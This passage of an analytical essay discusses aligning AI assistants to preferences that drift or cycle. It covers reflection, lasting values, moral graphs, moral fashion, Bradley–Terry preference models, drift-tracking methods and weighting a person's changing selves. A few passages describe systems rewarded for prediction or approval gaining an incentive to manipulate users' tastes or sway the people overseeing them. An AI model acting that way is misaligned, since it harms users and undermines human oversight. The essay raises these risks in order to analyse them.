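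A limit on distance would prevent the horrible holiday, but it would not stop the circle of homes, because the woman readily agrees to each move. A check for spread would work better for the two books. The assistant could predict the reader's conclusion under both orders and, if the predictions differ, tell her and let her decide.

### What could be learned from data

False beliefs are the easiest part of reflection to study, because an assistant can supply the missing fact and see what the person does. Later approval is also easy to record, but only for the option the person chose. If Mary chose the cheap plan and is content with it, she can't report how content the expensive one would have made her.

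People can describe their preferences about their preferences. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70 per cent agreed that they had a self-control issue and 22 per cent disagreed. Many people apparently have desires they would rather not act on, though one question can't show which desires these are or how long people will want to resist them. Pettigrew suggests using what people say and how they have chosen before to estimate how much they care about their future selves. He adds that some people have not yet decided how much they care.

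Nobody has reflected for a thousand years with complete information, so researchers have nothing to check such predictions against. They could test a system on short reflections, such as a week's thought about buying a house. But accuracy over a week would be weak evidence of accuracy over much longer periods, since small early differences can grow, as they did for the reader with the two books.

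Cycles allow a more practical check. A researcher could give the coat buyer the same facts and the same time to think in a wide year and again in a narrow one. If her answers match, her considered view probably doesn't depend on the phase of her taste. If they differ, the assistant still can't tell from her reflection which year's answer to trust. The check would take about a year in her case, but for a style that returns after twenty years, the second interview would come roughly ten years after the first.

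## Aligning to stable underlying values

If the coat buyer, even after careful thought, wants a wide coat one year and a narrow one the next, her assistant could ask what she wants a coat for. She might want to look up to date or to feel at ease among her friends, and that wish could stay the same as fashions change. The argument for serving such wishes is that changing tastes are means to lasting ends, that other people can discover those ends, and that most of us would rather have help with the ends than with our current tastes.

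Each of these claims could be false even if the other two were true. For example, she might have a lasting goal that nobody can identify, or one that she would not want an assistant to serve.

### Fixed tastes and growing skills

The boldest version of the argument comes from economics. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people. In their theory, people ultimately want things like music appreciation, social distinction or euphoria, and they produce these by combining goods such as records, coats or heroin with time and skill.

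Listening to music builds up what Stigler and Becker call consumption capital, a stock of experience that makes later listening more rewarding. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an hour of pop always gives a woman 5 units of appreciation, while an hour of jazz gives her 3 units at first and one more unit after every ten hours of listening. If she switches to jazz, she falls 30 units behind what pop would have given her over the first twenty hours and catches up by the fiftieth. An observer would see a pop fan turn into a jazz fan, although she wanted the most appreciation for her time throughout. An assistant that served this fixed taste would recommend jazz if she had more than fifty hours of listening ahead of her, even while she still enjoyed pop more.

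Heroin works the other way, because each use makes later euphoria harder to produce. If a user's demand for euphoria falls only a little as this happens, she takes more heroin over time but gets less euphoria. Stigler and Becker conclude that someone who foresaw this and used heroin anyway would be worse off if others stopped her. Jacobs reports the objection that some addicts admit themselves to clinics, which suggests that they are unhappy with their choices. Becker replied that they may have chosen sensibly at the time, without knowing how much one more dose would deepen the addiction.

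An assistant that accepted this theory would rarely overrule anyone. The theory assumes that people already choose the best means to their ends, so the assistant could improve on their choices only when it knew something they didn't.

The theory is also very hard to test. Suppose an hour of jazz is worth a × S to the listener, where a is how much she cares about jazz and S is her skill at appreciating it. Her choices depend only on the product, so if the product doubles, her listening history is consistent with either her taste or her skill having doubled. The economist Tyler Cowen made this objection in 1989, and the economist Joel Sobel later added that a modeller can choose the skills, the ends and the link between them freely. Jacobs concludes that the theory is practically irrefutable. He also cites a proof that models of addiction built on it are equivalent to models in which people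 form habits and foresee them.

A person's response to a new option can sometimes distinguish between explanations that all fit their past choices. If the coat buyer wants distinction, other sources of it should partly replace a fashionable coat. Stigler and Becker mention jewellery, large cars, elaborate parties and a respected occupation. Her assistant could find her a striking piece of jewellery and see whether she stops caring about the cut of her coat. If she still wants a wide one, distinction was probably not her only reason.

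### Broad values and particular choices

Psychologists who study basic values look for goals that people in very different societies share. According to research that Kanwal and Tran summarise, people across cultures organise their values around a small set of dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence. These values influence choices in many areas of life without determining them.

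Stable underlying values make poor instructions for an assistant because the same value can support conflicting choices. A woman who moves between a flat, a house and a cottage could defend any of the three as secure. The flat has neighbours close by, the house is on a quiet street, and the cottage is cheap enough to leave her some savings. Even if the assistant knew that she ranked security above achievement, it would not know which home to recommend.

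An assistant that knows only someone's broad values has to decide how to weigh them, and it may apply its own priorities. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) reports 366,120 forced choices by eight AI models in scenarios that set such values against each other. Five of the models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek V3.2, chose hedonism less often than any other value, in about 9 to 12 per cent of cases. If Alice told one of these models that she valued both health and pleasure, and it applied the same ranking, it would hardly ever order her a burger. The models also differ in their rankings. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, 92 per cent of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 74 per cent of the time and ranked both security and self-direction above it.

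### Finding values by interview

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which are meant to be more specific than a list of broad values and more lasting than a ranking of options. These models record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. They should be able to distinguish love, responsibility and community from fads and addictions.

They describe four ways to do this, which designers can combine. Designers can accept only considerations that are part of living well, which rules out means such as acquiring wealth. Designers can also require that a value came from grappling with real moral situations, or that people accept it as a justification for acting. They can ask whether a consideration seems good from many standpoints, as honesty usually does. Or they can ask whether it improves on another value by correcting an omission or showing how to balance two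 others. For instance, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as parts of respect for the person she is talking to.

A preference for wide coats would fail most of these tests. But someone who treats dress as an art might sincerely consider keeping up with fashion part of living well, and an AI designer who filtered out that value would be imposing a view about clothes.

*Full-Stack Alignment* builds on an interview method that three of its contributors had already tried. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* describes the method, in which a chatbot running on GPT-4 asks a person what she pays attention to when she makes a certain kind of choice. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might look for one that is open and intimate enough for a proper conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because the opening hours matter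 only for getting dinner. If she answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks what good thing the slogan protects. If she gets stuck, it asks about a time when she lived by the value, or about someone she admires for it. The result is a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to.

Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a character moves from one value to another, and say whether the character became wiser. A value counts as wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other in that situation. When most participants say the character did, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one, building a network they call a moral graph. They find the leading values with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a value that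 other arrows point to.

The trial had 500 participants, who matched the American population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each considered how a chatbot should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97 per cent ended up with a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89 per cent of participants thought their own value was placed fairly in it.

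These results are good evidence that the method helps people say what they care about, but much weaker evidence that what they care about will last, because the trial did not interview them again months later. Participants were as likely to endorse cards written for a different question (38.3 per cent of the time) as cards written for their own question (38.2 per cent). The researchers take this to mean that values carry over to new situations, as lasting ends should. It could also mean that the cards are too general to depend much on the question, and the software had already selected cards that resembled each person's own.

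Another weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers accept that a convincing story might sway people. A useful check would be to show other participants an equally convincing story in which the character moves the opposite way. If they also called that change wiser, the arrow would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the two values.

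People compare two values at a time and judge which is wiser, so a moral graph can contain a cycle, as a series of house moves can. The trial produced one small cycle, and the researchers left its arrows out. They expect cycles where one group can win only if another loses, and they suggest training separate models for different people or taking a vote. Neither would help a person whose idea of what is wiser moves in a cycle over the years. Edelman and colleagues describe work on thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

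### When the lasting motive is status

In most of the models of fashion described earlier, people have a fixed motive, such as the wish to stand out or to be in the right company. Stigler and Becker call it a demand for social distinction and point out that distinction is scarce. When one person gains some, others usually lose some, so it is largely a positional good, whose worth to its owner depends on what others have. An assistant may be able to get more of it for one user, but if everyone has an assistant trying to do this, they can't all succeed.

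Suppose two women go to the same parties, and each has an assistant that buys her clothes. A designer coat costs £100 more than an ordinary one. Having the better coat is worth £150 to either woman, having the worse one is as bad for her as losing £150, and having matching coats makes no difference. The table shows the result of each choice for one of them, in pounds.

| | The other woman has an ordinary coat | The other woman has a designer coat |
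|---|---|---|
| She has an ordinary coat | 0 | −150 |
| She has a designer coat | 50 | −100 |

Her assistant does better by buying the designer coat, whatever the other assistant does. The same is true for the other woman, so both end up £100 worse off than if both had bought ordinary coats. Each assistant has correctly identified a lasting motive and served it as well as it could. (Pesendorfer's finding that a ban on fashion can benefit every consumer rests on a similar contest.)

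Stigler and Becker's theory also predicts that people spend more on distinction when everyone's income rises than when only their own does, because other people's spending lowers their standing. If AI assistants saved money for all their users, the users might spend much of the savings on competing for distinction.

The contest would be less wasteful if the women competed through gifts to approved charities, which Stigler and Becker list among the things that bring distinction. A gift does some good whoever wins. The two assistants could also agree to buy ordinary coats. Edelman and colleagues propose that AI agents negotiate by making commitments to each other based on their values, which could support such a deal. But each woman would gain £50 if her assistant alone broke the deal, so the assistants would need some way to check each other's purchases.

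A person can have a motive all her life and still not want anyone to serve it. In an interview, the coat buyer might talk about creativity and never mention status. If her assistant inferred from her receipts that she was after status, it might be right about her motive and still give her help she would refuse. The methods that Edelman and colleagues describe might well reject status as a value. The assistant would then have to disregard the most stable feature of her behaviour and find another reason to prefer one coat to another.

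### Averaging out moral fashion

Values that people do endorse may come and go as well. In *What You Can't Say*, Graham (2004) argues that moral fashions are as arbitrary as fashions in clothes, and as hard for the people who follow them to notice. In his account, ambitious people adopt a moral fashion to distinguish themselves, and then a much larger group adopts it for fear of standing out. This resembles the models of conformists and nonconformists.

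One of his remedies is to compare present ideas with those of other times and places. If many societies have thought something harmless and ours forbids it, ours may be mistaken. His example is a Harvard brochure from the early 1990s that advised staff not to compliment colleagues or students on their clothes. Few other cultures have had such a rule, so he suspects it was a passing taboo.

In *Beware Moral Fashion*, Hanson treats this as a kind of averaging, in which people find the most distorted morals of their own time and replace them with an average from other times. (Graham only asks readers to consider whether a forbidden idea might be true.) Hanson thinks averaging would work if moral fashion varied within a limited range, as clothing does. People will give up only so much comfort, convenience and money for fashion, so coats can't keep getting wider. But he believes morals behave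 more like a random walk, in which each change starts where the last one ended and nothing pulls them back.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose opinion on one moral question alternates between +10 and −10 from one generation to the next. Opinion on another starts at 0 and moves one point up or down each generation with equal probability, which makes it a random walk. The table gives each opinion's distance from 0, using the typical (root-mean-square) distance for the random walk.

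| Generations | Cycle: average of all generations | Random walk: latest opinion | Random walk: average of all generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 400 | 0 | 20 | 11.6 |

For the cycle, averaging a long enough record gives the centre almost exactly. For the random walk, the typical distance from the starting point after n generations is √n for the latest opinion and about √(n/3) for the average. Even if the starting point was sound, averaging removes only about two fifths of the drift, and the remaining error grows as the record gets longer. If the starting point was not special, the average only summarises past opinion.

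Graham's comparisons across places are more robust than his comparisons across eras. If 100 cultures started at 0 and wandered independently for 100 generations, the average of their latest opinions would typically be only 1 point from 0. If they all took the same steps, it would typically be 10 points away, as it is for a single culture. Hanson thinks that cultures have become much less varied and that their morals may be drifting in a shared direction. Comparing cultures would not cancel out that shared drift. His essay doesn't measure how far morals have moved, so the table shows only what would follow if he is right.

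Averaging has another problem, even when opinion does have a centre, because it gives the most weight to the views that lasted longest. Many societies accepted slavery for far more generations than they have condemned it, so slavery would look more acceptable under a plain average over recorded history than it does under present-day morals. The midpoint between two moral views may also be a view that nobody has ever held.

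Hanson notes that there is little fashion in screws or nails because engineers agree on how to judge them. His own remedy is for people to agree on a precise way to judge whole sets of morals, so that fashion has less room to change them. He admits that this is asking a great deal. For an AI designer it would also be circular, because such a measure is what the designer was looking for.

### Whether moral change has a direction

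A commenter on Hanson's essay replied that morality seems to him to be moving in a particular direction, roughly towards utilitarianism. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, lists changes that fit the idea of a direction. Many cultures once celebrated wars of conquest, and people condemn slavery and mass killing more widely than they used to. If values do have a direction, an AI might align to the values people are moving towards, rather than to their current values or an average.

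But a random walk would also look like progress to the people at the end of it. In the example above, opinion 100 generations ago typically differs from today's by 10 points, opinion 25 generations ago by 5, and opinion 4 generations ago by 2. Anyone who assumes that today's view is correct will think opinion has been moving toward the truth.

Schwitzgebel therefore suggests a test that doesn't depend on present opinion. He imagines 26 values, each on a scale from −1 to +1. If morality pulls cultures towards, say, +0.8 on one of them, cultures near that point should tend to stay there, and those far away should gradually approach it. If values change randomly, no position should be hard to leave, and different cultures should move in different directions. (Because the scale has ends, even a random walk would eventually average out near 0, but only because 0 is the midpoint.) One reader points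 out that a random walk with momentum could keep going the same way for a long time. Schwitzgebel agrees that this is a reason to compare many cultures instead of following one. He does not carry out the test, which would need records of moral attitudes over centuries.

Values can also move in one direction for reasons that aren't moral. According to research that Kanwal and Tran cite, generational differences in values are closely linked to economic security and institutional stability. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that early-life conditions shape people's core values, and that a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. If so, values might have moved in one direction because countries grew richer, and a long depression could reverse the change.

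On Inglehart's account, a society's values can change a lot while most individuals keep theirs for life. But Kanwal and Tran also summarise evidence that individuals' values change. Adolescents care more about novelty and social approval, while older people give more priority to emotional regulation and meaningful relationships. These values change slowly compared with the coat buyer's tastes. Her values may well be steady enough to guide a purchase that lasts two years, even if they are a poor guide to what she will care about at seventy.

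### Protecting values without freezing them

If the coat buyer has a lasting value and her assistant knows what it is, her cycle of preferences may not be a problem. If she wants to dress well without thinking about it, the plain coat will do for both years. If keeping up with fashion is part of the life she wants, the assistant could rent her a different coat each year. But if she simply likes wide coats in some years and narrow ones in others, for no further purpose, aligning to her underlying values doesn't determine which cut the assistant should choose.

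Treating tastes only as means to underlying values also leaves them open to manipulation. Suppose the listener who alternates between jazz and folk ultimately wants to relax in the evening, and her app pays less for jazz recordings than for folk. If the designers score the app on how relaxed she is, minus its costs, it can raise its score by making her always prefer jazz. She would relax just as well but lose the changes of mood she used to enjoy. The designers could count that variety among her values, but only if they knew about it.

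As with tastes, scoring an AI on people's current values can reward it for changing them, while fixing the values in advance can lead to lock-in. Suppose a general-purpose model continues to serve the values people reported in one year, people keep their values for life, and younger generations replace a quarter of the adults every fifteen years. After thirty years, the model would be serving values collected from only half of its users. If it had meanwhile taught the young to share the old values, surveys would show a better fit, and its developers might mistake lock-in for success.

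Edelman and colleagues try to avoid this by allowing values to change when the change is an improvement, and by letting people inspect and contest an assistant's record of their values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* suggests that a superintelligent AI could add its own values and arrows to the moral graph, with people checking whether each step is a gain in wisdom. That would leave room for moral learning, but people would be judging arguments from a system far more persuasive than GPT-4. If their approval raised the system's score, it would have an incentive to influence the judgement that the safeguard depends on.

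Whether anyone can learn lasting values from data depends on the kind of data. Past choices fit too many different ends, while interviews get closer but record only what a person says on one day. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* retested its models on some scenarios after three or four weeks, and also varied the wording, to separate sensitivity to wording from plain inconsistency. Researchers could do the same with people and their values cards. For the coat buyer, though, that gap would usually fall within a single phase of her taste. They would need to interview her in a wide year and again in a narrow one, and check whether both cards led the assistant to the same coat.

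## How preference learning handles noise, drift and cycles

Suppose the coat buyer picks a wide coat ten times in a row and then a narrow one. Her assistant should ignore the last choice if she clicked on the wrong picture (noise) but adapt to it if her taste has changed (drift). The standard methods for learning preferences treat every such surprise as noise, because they assume that all her choices come from one fixed ranking.

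### Fitting scores to comparisons

Most of these methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each option i a score uᵢ, and the chance that someone picks i over j depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i over j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

With equal scores, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 raises it to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent.

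Developers fit the model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With only two options, the fitted model reproduces the observed share. If people chose A over B 80 per cent of the time, A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. In RLHF the options are possible answers to a prompt, and there are far too many to score one by one. A neural network therefore computes each score from the prompt and the answer, which lets it predict preferences for prompts nobody has rated.

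Pooling data from different times can hide a strong preference. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer A to B in the first half of the data and 20 per cent do in the second half. Overall, A wins half of the comparisons, so the model gives A and B equal scores, even though a large majority preferred one of them at any given time. Always predicting the current favourite would be right 80 per cent of the time, but the pooled model would be right only half the time. It would also give the same scores if people had been indifferent throughout.

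The woman who keeps moving from flat to house to cottage and back presents a similar problem. In each cycle she chooses each home once and rejects it once, so all three get the same score. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the model always implies one consistent order, so it cannot represent a pattern like rock-paper-scissors.

### How often people change their answers

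*Moral Change or Noise?* tested how steady people's moral choices are. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and sessions were about two days apart. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, of whom 132 completed all five.

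Every session included the same six comparisons, each shown twice, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. On average, people changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

A person's answer can change while their reasoning stays the same, especially if the two patients seem about equally deserving. To look for changes in reasoning, the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. They applied each person's models to the same 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how much the models' predictions agreed beyond chance. They split people into four groups at the median of both measures.

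| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more on the fact that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but they began by using more facts |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many facts in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The weight they gave each fact shifted a lot |

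This doesn't completely separate noise from changed reasoning. A model fitted to 60 noisy answers will be noisy too, so some people may seem to have changed their reasoning when they were only inconsistent. The two measures had a correlation of 0.65. But there was a slight tendency for models from distant sessions to disagree more than models from neighbouring ones, and noise alone would not cause that.

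Unstable people were also harder to predict. A Bradley–Terry model trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, although that model made more errors in every group. Predictions for people unstable on both measures also got worse with time since training in three of four tests.

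The researchers could not tell from the choices why people had changed. Those who came to rely on fewer facts may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. Those who kept using many facts may not have formed a settled view, or may have thought that such a serious decision deserved a fresh look each time. The researchers conclude that designers need to ask people for their reasons. That would help, but the people with the steadiest answers tended to describe their own reasoning less accurately, naming more facts than their choices reflected.

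### Forgetting old answers

The simplest response to drift is to retrain the model regularly, but this achieves little if the old data stay in the training set. Suppose the coat buyer's assistant has records of five years when she bought wide coats and five when she bought narrow ones, and then adds another narrow year. Narrow coats go from 50 to 55 per cent of her purchases, so the model's predictions would barely change, even though she now wants only narrow coats.

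A sliding window solves this by using only the most recent comparisons. Discounting keeps all of them but gives older ones less weight. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) added discounting to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They multiply a comparison's weight by a number γ for each time step that has passed. When γ is 0.95, the weight halves every 13 or 14 steps.

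Tests of the method used artificial drift. In one test, preferences moved gradually from typical American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounted DPO predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60 per cent of the time, and ordinary DPO about 55 per cent. When preferences changed suddenly, the gap could reach 20 percentage points. It was widest when the change came late, because most of the data came from before the change. Discounting did not reduce accuracy when preferences stayed the same.

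Both methods forget everything at the same rate, although often only some of a person's preferences have changed. Someone who used to want short answers and now wants long ones still wants them to be accurate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) introduces a method that forgets selectively, for systems that show a person one option at a time and see only her rating of that option. Such a system tracks how certain it is about different features of the options, and normally its certainty only grows. When an option gets an unexpected rating, PEARL lowers the system's certainty about that option's features only, so the system experiments more with those features.

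PEARL beat sliding windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points in tests on 1,500 people's ratings of answers from 21 language models. The tests simulated drift by inverting some people's ratings, which reverses all of a person's preferences at once, so the result is better evidence that PEARL can identify which people have changed than that it can identify which of their preferences have changed.

All of these methods need feedback on what the system did. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if preferences can switch even once, an assistant that ignores such feedback can keep making mistakes for as long as it runs. If the assistant corrects itself at its first mistake after each switch, the expected number of mistakes grows only with the number of switches. The proof assumes that one correction reveals the new preference, which is reasonable for "no sugar" but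 less so for a taste in music.

### Starting again, or remembering

A system can wait for evidence of a change instead of forgetting steadily. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) combines an ordinary learning method with a detector that restarts it when average results shift, and tests the combination in nine simulated settings. The designer has to decide how large a shift should trigger a restart. A lower threshold catches more real changes but also causes more restarts because of noise. When the data already cover the whole period, a method can search them for the dates of changes. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) does this for rankings, with a penalty for each change point so that the method does not treat every small fluctuation as a change.

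Restarting is a poor strategy when old preferences return, because the system discards information it will soon need. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on ten months of check-ins from a location app, whose users tended to visit offices and coffee shops on weekday mornings and bars at night. The scores are multiples of what random recommendations achieved.

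| Method | New York | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that nothing changes | 4.7 | 10.4 |
| Detects changes and replaces outdated models | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| Discards what it learned before the last change | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Uses the time of the week as an input | 8.5 | 14.0 |

Both methods that discard old knowledge did worse than the one that ignores change. Where people go on a Monday morning depends on their jobs as well as their tastes, so changes in where they go reflect both. A learning system faces the same problem whichever of the two has changed.

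A model with a hidden state can keep what it has learned about each phase. Suppose an assistant assumes that the coat buyer is in either a wide phase or a narrow one, that she picks the cut she currently favours with 80 per cent probability, and that she has a 10 per cent chance of changing phase each month. It puts the probability that she was in a wide phase last month at 95 per cent. If she picks a narrow coat this month, the probability that she is now in a narrow phase rises to only 39 per cent, so the assistant treats the choice as a probable slip. If she picks another narrow coat next month, the probability rises to 74 per cent. When she returns to wide coats, the assistant only has to recognise the phase, because it has already learned her preferences for it. For gradual drift, the hidden state can be a number that changes slightly at each step.

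*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) tries to infer a person's current reward function from a few examples, so that the model doesn't need retraining when her preferences change. It finds that pairwise choices alone don't provide enough information for this, and recommends collecting richer kinds of feedback.

### When old data point the wrong way

Old data are usually a weaker guide than new data, but in a cycle they can be worse than none. Suppose a taste swings smoothly back and forth and takes a time T to complete a full cycle. The correlation between the taste now and the taste a time L ago is

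cos(2πL/T)

An estimate that is T/4 old therefore has a correlation of 0 with the present taste and carries no information about it. One that is T/2 old has a correlation of −1, so it indicates the opposite of the present taste. One that is T old is as accurate as a new one. For a fashion that returns every twenty years, five-year-old data would be useless, ten-year-old data would be misleading, and twenty-year-old data would be accurate.

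The coat buyer's taste switches abruptly each year, so T is two years. Suppose her assistant goes by whichever cut she chose more often in a sliding window of length W covering her most recent choices, and she chooses often enough for noise not to matter. After each switch, it takes half the window's length for choices of the new cut to outnumber choices of the old one, so the assistant is right 1 − W/T of the time. The last column shows how often it would be right if it instead used discounting with the same average age of data.

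| Window | Average age of the data | Window is right | Discounting is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 88% | 91% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 75% | 83% |
| 1 year | 6 months | 50% | 72% |
| 18 months | 9 months | 25% | 66% |
| 2 years | 1 year | Always a tie | 62% |

A window of one full period averages the cycle away, because it always contains a year of each taste. An 18-month window is worse, since the assistant would do better to recommend the opposite of what it found. Discounting does better because it gives the most weight to the latest choices, so its estimate always switches before the new year is half over. It loses this advantage if developers stop updating the model after deployment. A model that correctly learned her taste at the end of a wide year would be wrong for the whole next year.

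Very short windows leave less data to average out the noise, although the table seems to favour them. If her taste never changed and she made one choice a month, picking her favoured cut 80 per cent of the time, a one-month window would be wrong in 20 per cent of months and a three-month window in 10 per cent. The best length depends on how noisy her choices are and how quickly her taste changes, and the assistant has to estimate both from the same receipts.

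Fading interest is also ambiguous, because a taste that will return in a year looks the same while it is fading as one that has gone for good. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 records of how people engaged with particular categories of content over time. In 77 per cent of them people kept coming back to the category, and in 13 per cent their interest faded. The paper recommends giving less weight to a preference that later behaviour no longer supports, which is sensible if the interest has gone for good. To tell whether it has, a system needs a record that includes earlier returns. That would take at least two full cycles, which means four years for the coat buyer and forty for a twenty-year fashion.

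### Looking for what moves the preference

A preference that seems to drift may follow a stable rule that depends on something the model leaves out. Suppose a woman picks narrow coats 80 per cent of the time in years when 70 per cent of people wear wide ones, and wide coats 80 per cent of the time in years when only 30 per cent do. The Bradley–Terry model sees her preference reverse. Fang and colleagues describe versions of the model with extra inputs, and here the input can be the share of people wearing each cut, x:

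P(wide over narrow) = 1/(1 + e^(−(u_wide − u_narrow + v(x_wide − x_narrow))))

The two cuts now get equal scores, and v is about −3.47 in both kinds of year. She has not changed. She likes whichever cut is less common, as the nonconformists do in Matsuyama's model of fashion, and a conformist would have a positive v. The rule can also be tested, because it predicts that if 90 per cent of people wore wide coats, she would choose one only about 6 per cent of the time.

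The same approach works for the woman with three homes. If the model takes her current home as an input, it can learn a consistent ranking for each home, and her moves no longer look contradictory.

Other inputs might fit equally well by coincidence. If the crowd switches every year, the model could predict her coat choices from whether the year is odd or even. Her assistant would need data from a year when the crowd broke its pattern to tell whether she was responding to the crowd or the year.

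An input helps most if its values recur. Son and colleagues added the time step to each prompt, but it made no meaningful difference, probably because they numbered the steps from 1 to 100 and tested the model on step 101, which it had never seen. Shen and colleagues' system could reuse what it had learned about Monday mornings because they recur every week.

Events in a person's life can also predict a change in their preferences. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six related preferences before and after a new experience they had planned. After 17.5 per cent of these experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least 3 points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may be noise, because the estimate doesn't subtract how much ratings move without a new experience. Most of the participants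 worked in data annotation or AI training, so they may not be typical.

Li and colleagues then used language models to write six months of conversations between simulated users and an assistant. In one case, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but mentions only the new job. The researchers gave 25 AI models the conversations and asked them to pick which of five replies suited the user's current preferences. The best model was right 52.8 per cent of the time. All 25 chose the reply that matched the old preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the four wrong replies.

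GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were no more accurate when given only the relevant conversations, so finding the right passage wasn't the main difficulty. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points, respectively. Searching the history for relevant messages lowered accuracy in the models tested with it, because a message about a new job contains nothing about a preferred style of advice.

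When three people judged 60 of these changes, the majority agreed with the intended new preference in 87 per cent of cases. An assistant that got better at such inferences could still be wrong about a particular person, since many chief executives presumably still enjoy a Socratic discussion. The assistant could ask the person what they prefer.

### Data that the system has influenced

The usual statistical theory for Bradley–Terry models assumes that the options people compare are chosen independently of how much they like them. Recommenders routinely break this assumption because they show people options they predict those people will like. If an assistant shows the coat buyer only wide coats, her purchases can't reveal that she now prefers narrow ones.

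Suppose a listener left alone would choose jazz 45 per cent of the time and folk 55 per cent, but 30 per cent of the time she plays whatever her app suggests. If the app always suggests jazz, jazz makes up 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.45 of her listening, or 61.5 per cent. If it always suggests folk, jazz makes up only 31.5 per cent. So if the app suggests whatever she has played most, her listening will confirm its first guess, whichever genre that was. Retraining the app on more of the same data will only increase its confidence in that guess.

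The app could find out by choosing its suggestions by coin toss for a while and recording each one. She would play jazz 61.5 per cent of the time after a jazz suggestion and 31.5 per cent after a folk one. The 30-point difference is how often she follows suggestions. She chooses for herself the other 70 per cent of the time, so dividing 31.5 by 0.7 gives her own preference for jazz, 45 per cent. Some randomness also helps a system keep up with changing preferences. In a simulation in *PREFER* (2026), a study of personalised review summaries, a version that selected its evidence partly at random recovered better from a change in preferences than one that did not.

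Random suggestions can't undo influence that has already happened. If months of jazz have made her fonder of it, her responses to random suggestions will reflect the taste she has now, not the one she would have had without the app. A system can make someone easier to predict by keeping her taste fixed, so rewarding it for accurate predictions over a long period can create an incentive to influence her. Low prediction error might mean that the app follows her cycle well or that it has stopped the cycle.

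### What tracking leaves undecided

Better tracking would prevent many mistakes, such as recommending things based on last year's tastes as if they were current. But every method for handling drift also requires deciding which preferences to estimate. Son and colleagues explicitly prioritize present preferences, and point out that a model trained on them will later serve people according to their past preferences. In their method, a smaller γ gives older answers less weight. Discounting old answers because they are poor evidence of what someone wants today is a statistical choice, but it becomes a moral one if she still has a claim to have them respected.

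Even with perfect tracking of preferences, Alice's assistant would have to choose between her two instructions about fast food, and the coat buyer's assistant would need a rule for weighing one year's taste against the next year's.

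## Proposals that do not pick a single preference

Even if the coat buyer's assistant knew her taste in every past and future year, it would not know which year's taste to buy for. But it may not have to choose one. It could combine her tastes into one score, act only when they all agree, or follow rules about how her tastes may change while leaving open which of them it ought to serve.

### A vote for each self

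Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person whose values change as a group that has to decide together. The group's members are her selves at different times, each with the values she has then. In one example, Aneri can train as a police officer or take a conservation job with her local council. The conservation job would suit her present values, while police work would frustrate her. But police training would probably lead her to value conformity more, and police work would then suit her very slightly better than the conservation job suits her now.

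Under Pettigrew's rule, the value of an outcome o is

U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o)

where uᵢ(o) is how good one self considers the outcome and wᵢ is the weight of that self. The weights add up to 1, and the person picks the option with the highest expected value of U. She uses only her present beliefs to judge how likely each outcome is. As Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains, Pettigrew thinks that defensible present beliefs already take her other beliefs into account.

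With equal weights on the coat buyer's two tastes, the plain coat averages 7 and the other coats 6 each, so the plain coat wins. It would win in a narrow year too. The plain coat comes first as long as each taste gets between 3/8 and 5/8 of the total weight.

### How much each self should count

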